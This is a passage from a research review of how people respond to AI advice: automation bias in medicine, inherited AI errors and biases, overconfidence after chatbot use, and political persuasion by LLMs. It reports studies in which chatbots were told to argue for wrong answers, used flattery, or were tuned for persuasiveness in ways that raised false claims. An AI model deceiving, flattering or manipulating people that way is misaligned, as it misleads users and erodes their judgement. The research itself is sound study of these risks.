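Half of the doctors saw ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three doctors who did not know which group each participant was in then graded the diagnostic reasoning. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the unaltered-advice group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

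The doctors with flawed advice still had sound advice on three of their six cases, so the drop on the other three was probably about twice the average. That drop combines the harm done by bad advice with the loss of the good advice that the control group had, and the trial can't separate the two because no group worked without ChatGPT. It also can't show whether the course made any difference, because everyone had taken it.

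### Susceptibility and net harm

Experiments with planted errors measure how people respond when an AI is wrong. To find out whether using the AI does more harm than good, researchers also need to know how often it is wrong and how well people do without it. If e is the share of cases that the AI gets wrong, then:

accuracy with AI = (1 − e) × accuracy when the AI is right + e × accuracy when the AI is wrong

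Putting Dratsch and colleagues' results into this formula shows how strongly the outcome depends on e.

| Share of cases the AI gets wrong | Inexperienced radiologists correct | Very experienced radiologists correct |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (as in the experiment) | 61.7% | 71.3% |
| 10% | 73.7% | 78.6% |
| 5% | 76.7% | 80.5% |

Suppose the inexperienced radiologists would have classified 65% of the images correctly on their own. An AI that is wrong 30% of the time would make them slightly less accurate, and one that is wrong 10% of the time would make them considerably more accurate, even though they are equally susceptible to the errors of both. At an error rate of about 25%, the AI would leave their overall accuracy unchanged. Sánchez notes that the error rate in the experiment was far above that of systems in clinical use.

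The calculation assumes that people respond to errors the same way no matter how common the errors are. But radiologists who rarely catch the AI making an error may check it less, and those who often do may start ignoring its advice. The next section covers how well people learn how reliable an AI is.

The best evidence on the net effect comes from breast screening in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI sorted mammograms by whether they needed one reader or two, and helped radiologists spot cancers. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer.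 Sánchez reports that, in an earlier analysis of the trial, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with 44% less reading work.

Cancers diagnosed between screenings, called interval cancers, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. If the AI had helped radiologists find only additional harmless cancers while causing them to overlook dangerous ones, the rate should have been higher with AI. The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes a large hidden harm unlikely. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

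This result is compatible with automation bias. In an invented example, an AI flags 80 of 100 cancers. Working alone, radiologists find 64 of those 80 and 10 of the other 20, for a total of 74. With the AI's help, they find 75 of the flagged cancers but only 6 of the others, because they search less elsewhere. The total rises to 81, close to the Swedish figure, but the radiologists miss four cancers that they would have found unaided. The trial compared two ways of organising screening that also differed in the number of readers, so it does not isolate how the AI's marks affected radiologists' judgement.

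There is much less evidence on the net effects of LLMs. Sánchez found only one eligible randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that compared doctors with and without an LLM. In that trial, by Goh and colleagues, 50 US doctors worked through complex cases. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors gained little from a model that outperformed them, which looks more like the underuse described in the previous section than like automation bias. GPT-4 and ChatGPT-4o are both old models. A better model makes fewer errors, but doctors may not be any better at spotting the errors that remain.

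### Errors that outlast the AI

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether people who follow wrong AI advice go back to their own judgement when the AI is switched off. It used a made-up disease that anyone could learn to diagnose from images of tissue with dark and light cells. Half the participants learned that a sample with more dark cells was positive and one with more light cells was negative, and the other half learned the reverse. A fictitious AI labelled 60 images and got 50 right, but it always mislabelled samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

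People could do this task easily without help. In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those without AI misclassified an average of 0.7 of the ten 40/60 samples, while those with the AI misclassified 2.2. The number of errors varied widely between people, so the average of 2.2 probably combines many who rarely followed the AI's wrong advice with some who usually did.

The second experiment added a phase in which nobody had AI advice. Participants with AI advice misclassified 35% of the 40/60 samples, compared with 6% in the group that never had it. After the advice was removed, they still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% in the other group. In the third experiment, their error rate fell from 37% to 33% when the advice was removed, which was not a statistically significant drop.

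Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for why the error persisted. People may have needed time to start examining the images carefully again after relying on the AI's labels, or they may have learned a rule from the AI, such as "40% dark is enough". Samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells help distinguish these explanations, because the AI had never labelled such a sample and the instructions gave no answer for them. Former users still tended to classify them in the direction of the AI's error. In the third experiment, they did so in 3.7 of 5 cases on average, compared with 2.7 of 5 among people who had not yet used the AI. Carelessness alone would not push the answers in one direction, so at least some people had probably learned the AI's rule.

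When asked afterwards, 58% of the AI's users in the second experiment and 81% of participants in the third said they had detected errors in its advice. Noticing that an AI is sometimes wrong is evidently not enough for people to know which of their own answers they should reconsider.

The unaided phase immediately followed the AI phase, so these experiments show only that errors persist within a single session. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a follow-up that tests warnings as a remedy, cites a real-world case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions shifted unintentionally after they repeatedly saw an AI's predictions.

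Long use of AI might also weaken people's skills, even if they don't learn any particular error from it. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who search the bowel for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The endoscopists may have become less watchful because they had grown used to the AI's prompts. But the researchers compared two periods without assigning anyone at random, so a change in the patients could also have caused the difference.

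### Small biases that grow

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) began with a barely measurable human bias, whereas Vicente and Matute gave their AI a large and obvious one. Glickman and Sharot showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

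Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition AI on these answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets. An AI can exaggerate a bias like this when its training data are noisy. Suppose 53% of the answers were "more sad" but they were matched to images at random. The images wouldn't help the AI predict the answers, so it would do best by always predicting "more sad", which would be right 53% of the time. When Glickman and Sharot trained the AI on random answers like these, it predicted "more sad" every time. When they trained it on accurate answers with the same 3-point bias, its bias stayed at 3 points.

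In the last step, new participants judged 300 sets of faces. For each set, they gave an answer, saw another answer and could then change their own. The other answers came from either the biased AI or people, and the researchers sometimes mislabeled the source.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Own first answers "more sad", first to last block |
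|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| AI | Human | 16.8% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| Human | AI | 31.8% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| Human | Human | 11.3% | No significant change |

The last column matters most here because it counts the answers people gave before they saw the AI's answer to the same faces, so they can't have been copying it. They had learned to see faces as sadder. The AI's larger bias contributed to this. So did the belief that the answers came from an AI, which made people two to three times as likely to change their minds after a disagreement. Glickman and Sharot point out that learning from the AI could be rational for someone who believes it is better at the task.

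A second experiment shows that people can become more biased without becoming less accurate overall. The 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots on a screen were travelling to the right. One algorithm always gave the correct figure, and another was about 25 points too high on average. After working with the second algorithm, people's own estimates averaged 2.7 points too high, compared with 0.6 at the start. But their typical error was 14.7 points, about the same as the 15.0 at the start, because a shift of two points makes little difference to estimates that already miss by 15 in either direction. Working with the accurate algorithm reduced the typical error to 13.5 points.

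Participants reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the researchers measured equally large effects.

Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32% of trials before seeing these pictures and in 38% afterwards. People who instead looked at abstract patterns showed no significant change.

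The term "feedback loop" somewhat overstates what the experiments tested. Bias passed from people to an AI and from the AI to other people, but the researchers did not train another AI on the answers of the people who had become more biased. The experiments also did not establish how long the acquired bias lasts.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

People can also take on an AI's view when they are not asking for advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with text suggestions from an LLM configured to argue either that it is good or that it is bad, while a control group wrote without suggestions. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the posts, and the writers answered a survey about their own attitudes to social media.

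The assistant's side of the argument influenced both the writers' posts and their survey answers. The posts alone would be weak evidence of a change in opinion, since a writer in a hurry may accept a sentence she doesn't believe. The survey answers are better evidence that the writers' own opinions changed, but they don't show whether the change lasted or made those opinions more accurate.

*When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias in predictive text, describes earlier experiments in which people wrote more positive reviews when the suggested text leaned positive and more negative ones when it leaned negative. It also cites evidence that suggestions of a whole paragraph influence opinions more than shorter ones. This may be because a paragraph can contain a complete argument, while a single word can only slightly change a sentence.

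*Reactive Writers* (2026) examines how this influence might work, and its explanation resembles the one for automation bias. The suggestions draw a person's attention while she is still working out what to say. She then judges the assistant's ideas when she might have been coming up with her own. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant showed them. The study did not isolate cause and effect, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

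If this is right, writers will find this kind of influence hard to notice. Imagine someone who believes that social media helps families keep in touch and also that it keeps teenagers awake at night. An assistant that favours social media suggests a sentence about families, and she accepts it because she agrees with it. She never reads anything she thinks is false. To detect the slant, she would have to notice that the assistant hadn't suggested a sentence about teenagers, much as a radiologist would have to notice a cancer that the AI had left unmarked.

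## Judging how reliable the AI is and how well one has done

People who take advice from an AI have to weigh its accuracy against their own. According to *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people typically rely on an AI more when they believe it is accurate, and may rely on it less when they feel confident in their own knowledge, even if the AI is demonstrably reliable. They can be wrong about the AI or about themselves. The inexperienced radiologists in the previous section, for example, overrated the AI. Experience could correct such beliefs, but it helps most when people find out which answers were right.

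### Learning from feedback

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on whether people learn how reliable an LLM is. Participants first answered 30 hard two-choice questions and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of them with an LLM, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The researchers told the LLM which answer to argue for. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, in half of them or in none. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched. Some participants found out the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

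| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback | Switched if the LLM had always been right | Switched if it had been right half the time | Switched if it had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Least sure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Least sure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Sure and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | Sure and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, ended with a question the student felt very unsure about. Students who got feedback followed an LLM with a bad record much less often, but its record made no difference to those who didn't. Without feedback, an LLM that had just been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 89% of students. The LLM's influence doesn't account for all of the 61% in the first row, because people this unsure change their minds easily. The researchers estimated that about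 40% would have switched by chance.

The conversations made these students much more confident without making them more accurate. In the first experiment, their average confidence in the fifth answer rose from 21% to 76%, while the share who were right went from 51% to 47%.

In the third experiment, the fifth and last conversation was about a question that each of the 420 students had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, so the LLM was always wrong. (In a second version, covered below, the LLM gave only a one-line hint.) Among students who had learned from feedback that the LLM was right the first four times, it persuaded 67% (the figure in the table) to give up their correct answer. Among students who had talked to the same helpful LLM but got no feedback, it persuaded only 38%. Learning that the LLM was reliable made students easier to mislead when it was wrong. The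 difference between 48% and 38% in the last row could easily be due to chance.

Switching to the LLM's answer was still a reasonable bet. Across the experiments, 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so the odds that such an answer was right were about 55 to 45, or 1.2 to 1. Suppose a student concludes from the LLM's four correct answers that it is right 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1. If her errors and the LLM's are independent, then when the two disagree the odds favour the LLM's answer by 4 / 1.2, or about 3.3 to 1. If she instead trusts her own 95% confidence, her odds are 19 to 1 and she should keep her answer. Feedback showed students both that the LLM had been right on all four questions and that they had first answered two of them wrongly with high confidence.

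### Why people did not learn without feedback

In some earlier judge-advisor experiments, people did learn how good an adviser was without being told the answers. Jones and colleagues suggest that the form of the advice explains part of the difference. When people guess dates, an adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450 obviously knows little. When they choose between two options, they can't tell from a wrong answer how far off the adviser is, and an LLM can also argue for that answer.

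People can also judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them. Someone who is right on 70% of two-option questions will agree with an adviser who is right on 90% of them 66% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), and with one who guesses 50% of the time, so the better adviser agrees with her more. But on questions where she is right only 30% of the time, she will agree with the good adviser on just 34%, and would think the guesser was the better adviser. Jones and colleagues removed this clue by choosing questions so that students were right on half of the first four and the LLM agreed with them on half. Outside the laboratory, people can use agreement as a clue, but it is unreliable because a chatbot that always agreed with them would look like the best adviser.

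In the first four conversations of the second experiment, students without feedback switched answers in 83% of their disagreements with the helpful LLM and 53% of those with the unhelpful one. Afterwards, they estimated that the unhelpful LLM had been wrong more often. Yet in the fifth conversation they followed both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep an answer, but not to conclude that the LLM was unreliable.

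Even with feedback, students could not tell why the LLM was wrong. It had been instructed to mislead them, but students who had seen it fail four times thought this was about as likely as it having made mistakes.

The students in these three experiments came from one US university, got no reward for correct answers and had only five short conversations. People who use a chatbot for months may pick up signs of unreliability that don't show up in five conversations. It is also unusual for an LLM to be wrong every time, so the switching rates may not carry over to everyday use. The effect of feedback is still convincing, because the third experiment assigned feedback at random and reproduced the difference between the first two.

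### Human advisers

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, using 386 online participants with an average age of 37. Some played the adviser and argued in a chat window for whichever answer the researchers assigned. The rest received advice from a person or GPT-5 and learned the correct answer each time. They ended up choosing the adviser's answer in 83% of conversations with GPT-5 and 65% of conversations with a person.

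People were more likely to switch if the LLM had a good record, but a human adviser's record had no clear effect. In the fifth conversation, 90% of people switched if the LLM had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This result differs from the algorithm appreciation that Logg and colleagues found, because they gave people identical advice under two labels, whereas here the advice itself differed and was unlabelled. About half of the people with a human adviser believed they were talking to an AI, and they switched at about the same rate as those who believed they were talking to a person. The LLM's messages were roughly four times as long and contained more mathematics and scientific principles. Human advisers often argued badly even for the right answer, making false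 statements in 35% of those conversations (one wrote that helium makes a balloon defy gravity), compared with about 5% for the LLM. Learning that such an adviser had been right gave people little reason to think the adviser knew the subject.

Trust in the LLM was high from the start. In the first conversation, before it had any track record, people switched in 83% of their disagreements with it, compared with 50% for human advisers. There was little room for that figure to rise, and feedback mainly helped people learn when to trust the LLM less.

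### How much the truth helps

Users could judge an LLM's reliability without feedback if its arguments for wrong answers sounded worse. To test whether they do, Jones and colleagues pooled the first and fifth conversations from all four experiments. When LLMs argued for the right answer, they persuaded people in 81% of disagreements, compared with 71% when they argued for the wrong one.

The advantage was larger for people who had been more confident at the start. The researchers estimate it at about 17 percentage points for someone who began 90% confident and about 1 point for someone who began 50% confident. Almost all of it arose because people who were confident and right became harder to persuade. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, and on those questions the truth gave hardly any protection.

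Part of truth's advantage also came from the LLMs sometimes giving up their assigned position, almost always when it was false. Without those conversations, the overall advantage fell just short of statistical significance. Participants who said they enjoyed effortful thinking resisted persuasion better, but those who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability did not. A later section covers whether truth has more of an advantage in arguments about politics and conspiracy theories.

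### Cues that stand in for a track record

Without feedback, people have to judge an AI largely by how its answers sound, including how fluent they are. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes how quick, fluent answers weaken the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check. Someone who struggles with a probability problem can tell from the struggle that she may have it wrong. She gets no such warning when she reads a finished solution from an LLM, which can write just as smoothly when it is mistaken.

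The third experiment by Jones and colleagues roughly measures how much more persuasive an answer is when the LLM argues for it. Some students saw only a one-line message from the LLM naming the supposedly correct answer, while others talked with it. In the final round, where the LLM was always wrong, 17% adopted its answer after the one-line message and 42% after a conversation. Both groups had equally good reason to think the LLM was accurate, so the conversation itself more than doubled the share of students who were misled.

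Longer explanations might persuade people just by looking more thorough, but length is hard to separate from content. For example, GPT-5's long messages were also better informed than the short ones from human advisers. The number of messages in a conversation had little or no relation to whether people switched. This is evidence against the idea that more text is always more persuasive, but it doesn't show whether one long explanation is more persuasive than one short one.

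An AI's stated confidence is a better cue in principle, because it can vary from answer to answer and, if well calibrated, tells users which answers to doubt. But Stanford HAI's *Worse AI counterintuitively enhances human decision making and performance* reports a study by Kailas Vodrahalli, James Zou and colleagues in which people benefited more from an AI that seemed overconfident.

An AI that overstates its confidence can help people who give its advice too little weight. Suppose a user has no opinion of her own and the AI is 80% sure, or odds of 4 to 1. If she responds only to the square root of the AI's odds, she ends up at 2 to 1, or 67% confidence. If the AI instead overstates its confidence at 94%, or 16 to 1, she ends up at 4 to 1, which is the correct 80%. The same exaggeration would make someone who already gives the AI's stated confidence full weight far too confident. It also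 makes the AI's wrong answers more persuasive.

Some cues carry no information about accuracy. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* (2026), Mizrak, Kirgiz and Demirel asked 462 working adults to judge which of two populations was larger. After each answer, an AI recommended the other option. Half the participants received a plain recommendation, while for the other half the AI also acknowledged their point of view, called their first answer understandable and tailored its message to that answer.

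The friendlier wording multiplied the odds that people would follow correct advice by 1.8 and wrong advice by 1.5. If 40% of people would have followed the plain recommendation, about 55% would follow the friendlier one when it was correct and about 50% when it was wrong. The difference between the two factors could be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that the wording helped people tell good advice from bad. The researchers changed several features at once, and any of them could have caused the effect. Similarly, when Jones and colleagues analysed their transcripts, they found that flattery was the only feature of the LLM's opening message that predicted whether people would switch, though they had not varied it at random.

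### Giving up on "I don't know"

A person who can't tell whether an answer is right can decline to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI makes people less willing to decline. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Such details rarely appear in text online, and the researchers' LLM got almost all of the questions wrong.

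In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult the LLM declined 6%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared whether or not people wanted it, and the share of questions they declined fell from 35% to 1%.

The second experiment, with 812 people, also measured confidence. People without AI were well calibrated on average. They answered 28% of the questions correctly, and their confidence averaged 29.6 on a 100-point scale. Having AI lowered accuracy to 10% and raised average confidence to 75.9.

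Financial incentives helped a little. Other participants in the same experiment gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering paid off only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. With AI, they answered 17% correctly and their confidence averaged 73.5. They asked the LLM for advice slightly less often than participants without these incentives, but were hardly more likely to decline to answer.

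The questions were likely to mislead people, since most have good reason to expect an AI to know more about films than they do. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried them on more capable models, including GPT-5.5, which failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. The experiments therefore don't measure how often AI misleads people about films, but they do show that people rarely recognised that the AI was unreliable on this subject.

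### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from using a tool, such as a calculator, for part of a task while continuing to think. Their experiments used puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

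In the first experiment, 359 people solved seven such puzzles. About two-thirds of them could consult a GPT-4o chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong one to others. People without the chatbot got 45.8% right. Those who had it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened the chat on about half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time.

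The 80% figure overstates the harm, because many people would have given the same wrong answer unaided. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. Neither figure proves that people had stopped thinking. Someone could have considered the chatbot's answer and still made the same mistake, because these wrong answers are famous for seeming plausible. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where Shaw and Nave work, suggests that AI suppresses the feeling that something is wrong. That may be true, but figures for accuracy and confidence can't show it.

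Average confidence was 65.3% without the chatbot and 77.0% with it. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so its users got roughly 51% of the puzzles right, about 5 points more than people without it. Users were also more overconfident, with their confidence exceeding their accuracy by about 26 points, compared with 20 points for people without it.

This result depends heavily on how often the chatbot was wrong. If it had been wrong on 10% of the puzzles, and people had responded to its right and wrong answers as they actually did, they would have got 67% right (0.9 × 71.0 + 0.1 × 31.5). If their confidence had stayed at 77%, they would have been overconfident by 10 points, half as much as people working alone.

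In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, 450 people rated their confidence after every puzzle. Their confidence averaged 82.2% on puzzles where they could use the chatbot and 77.5% on one puzzle where they couldn't. Confidence did not differ significantly between puzzles where the chatbot was right and those where it was wrong. Still, people were somewhat more likely to be right when they felt surer.

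That experiment also gave some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and told them straight away whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback. The payments and feedback also made people much better at solving puzzles alone, which may explain part of the difference.

| | Correct without the chatbot | Correct when the chatbot was wrong |
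|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% |

Wrong answers from the chatbot lowered people's scores by about 12 points in the first row and 19 in the second, compared with working alone. Payment and feedback raised accuracy but did not make the chatbot's wrong answers less harmful. Because the chatbot's errors occurred at random, feedback could teach people that it was often wrong but not which of its next answers to doubt.

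### Estimating one's own score

People who do better with AI may still misjudge how well they did. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning problems from the US law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT-4o at least once on each problem. Afterwards they estimated how many they had solved and how many they would have solved without AI. The researchers compared their scores with those of 3,543 people who had worked on the same problems unaided in an earlier study.

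| | Actual score out of 20 | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 9.45 | 11.61 | 2.16 |
| With ChatGPT | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Difference | 3.53 | 4.89 | 1.36 |

With ChatGPT, a student with exactly these results would score about 3.5 points higher but estimate her score about 4.9 points higher, so she would do better but judge her score less accurately. She would expect to have 3.5 answers wrong when she actually had 7. If she needed 15 right to pass, she would believe she had enough, hand in the test without checking it again, and fail.

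In the first row of the table, the actual score comes from people in the earlier study, while the estimate is what ChatGPT users thought they would have scored alone. The 3.5-point overestimate with ChatGPT doesn't depend on that comparison. Fernandes and colleagues later repeated the finding in a second experiment. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, the research included people who worked without AI and offered extra pay for accurate self-assessment.

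Participants probably overestimated their own scores in large part because they overestimated ChatGPT. They thought it would have solved 17.7 of the problems on its own, but it averaged 13.65 when the researchers ran it 100 times. Someone who mostly copies an AI's answers will overrate her own score by about as much as she overrates the AI.

Participants also had little sense of which of their answers were wrong. Their confidence averaged 82% on correct answers and 77% on incorrect ones. People who reported more technical understanding of AI tended to overestimate their scores more, though the correlation was weak (0.21).

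People can also underestimate how well they will do. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 participants practised with or without an LLM and predicted their scores on a final test. On average, every group scored higher than it had predicted. The group without AI underestimated its score by 0.93 points and the group with ordinary AI help by 0.53, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Predicting a test score is a different task from judging earlier answers that an AI helped to produce, where people can easily mistake the AI's fluency for their own understanding.

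### Knowing what the AI contributed

To judge their own ability after using an AI, people also have to know how much of the work it did. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, compared students' reports of how much they relied on AI with what they actually did. The 342 Chinese undergraduates answered reasoning questions and rated their confidence. Two-thirds of them then discussed each question with ChatGPT before giving a final answer.

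Students who used ChatGPT without further guidance accepted 62.4% of its incorrect recommendations and became more confident in their final answers. Their reports of how much they had relied on it matched their behaviour rather poorly, averaging 0.41 on Ren's index of this agreement. The average was 0.59 among students who had to answer a short reflection prompt before their final answer. A later section covers such prompts as a remedy.

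After learning the correct answers, students who used ChatGPT without the prompt were also more inclined to take credit for their successes and blame ChatGPT or the difficulty of the task for their failures. This could distort what people learn from feedback. If a student accepts ten recommendations and eight are right, she may credit herself for the eight and blame the chatbot for the two errors. She would then underrate the chatbot and overrate how well she could have done without it.

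## How much AI conversation changes opinions, and why

The LLMs in the previous section mostly argued about questions that have a correct answer. Political questions usually don't, but researchers can still measure how much people's opinions change and check the AI's claims. They rarely ask how sure people are of their opinions.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Most of these experiments use the pre-and-post survey from the first section, with people rating a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after an AI argues for it. A control group has a neutral chat instead, or no persuasive chat at all. The result is:

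persuasive effect = average final rating after the persuasive chat − average final rating in the control group

Suppose both groups start at an average of 45, and the control group ends at 46 while the AI group ends at 56. The effect is 10 points, not 11, because the AI group would probably have gained a point anyway. Like an average weight on advice, this average doesn't show how much individuals differed. Someone who starts at 95 can gain only 5 points, so researchers often give a separate figure for people who disagreed at the start.

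### What makes an AI more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest study of this kind, with 19 LLMs and 707 UK political issues. Conversations could last 2 to 10 exchanges and averaged 7, over about nine minutes. The paper reports 76,977 participants, but this appears to be the number of completed surveys rather than people. The figure is the sum of the totals for three experiments, the commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* calls them surveys, and a later summary puts the number of people at 42,357.

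A conversation moved people's opinions by 9.4 points on average, and by 15.2 points among those who had disagreed at the start. The researchers then looked for what made the effect larger.

| Change | Points added | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power to train the model | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably of the same size | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
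| Choosing the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The first row is a projection from the study's models, which covered a very wide range of sizes. Larger models were more persuasive, but the second row shows that other differences can easily outweigh size. The two versions of GPT-4o differed only in post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable chatbot. OpenAI does not publish the details, so nobody outside the company can say which part of post-training made the newer version more persuasive.

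Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. For the method in the third and fourth rows, they used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would change the person's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the person saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older GPT-4o. The largest gain from such training was 51%. The method helped commercial models much less, possibly because their possible replies were too similar for the choice to matter. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most successful conversations made no significant difference.

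Changing the prompt was an easier way to make chatbots more persuasive. The researchers gave each chatbot one of eight instructions, most of them based on theories of persuasion. Telling it to provide facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two well-known techniques did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which means arguing from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens before arguing.

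Personalisation added little, although many people fear that AI will persuade voters by tailoring its arguments to each one. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods, and none added more than one point, even the most elaborate, which used the person's age, gender, party and other details. But every chatbot in the study could already respond to what the person wrote, so the test measured the effect of adding a profile to an ordinary chat, not the total effect of responding to the individual.

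Evidence is mixed on whether a conversation with an AI persuades people more than a single message does. Hackenburg and colleagues found that reading a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, compared with about 10.5 for a conversation with the same model. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one on controversial issues in the United States. The two studies differed in issues and design, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments deserve more weight because they were large enough to detect quite small differences.

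### More claims, and more false ones

Because the instruction to use facts had worked, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. GPT-4o did most of the counting, and professional fact-checkers who counted a sample by hand got similar numbers. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. Differences in information density could account for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness among all the versions tested and 75% among the commercial models.

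These figures are correlations. An instruction that produces more claims also produces longer and perhaps more authoritative messages, and any of these differences could explain the persuasion. Later experiments, covered below, directly varied the use of facts and the length of messages.

An LLM with access to web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and its ratings largely agreed with those of professional fact-checkers. It scored 81% of the claims above 50. The settings that made models more persuasive, however, tended to make them less accurate:

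- When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5 the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment, and 72% and 82% in another.
- The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower.
- Choosing the most persuasive reply cost the open models about 2 percentage points of accuracy.

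Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training. Such an AI would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5. It would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, while the average AI in the study made 5.6, with 16.0% inaccurate. By these figures, a person would hear about 6.6 inaccurate claims instead of 0.9, and about 15.5 accurate ones instead of 4.7. Nearly all of the additional claims would support the same side of the question.

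The false claims may be a by-product of making many claims rather than what persuades people. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that David Rand, a senior researcher on the study, suspects that a chatbot pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing them. In one test, the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. This test was weak because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence is that, among versions that made the same number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive.

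### AI against expert persuaders

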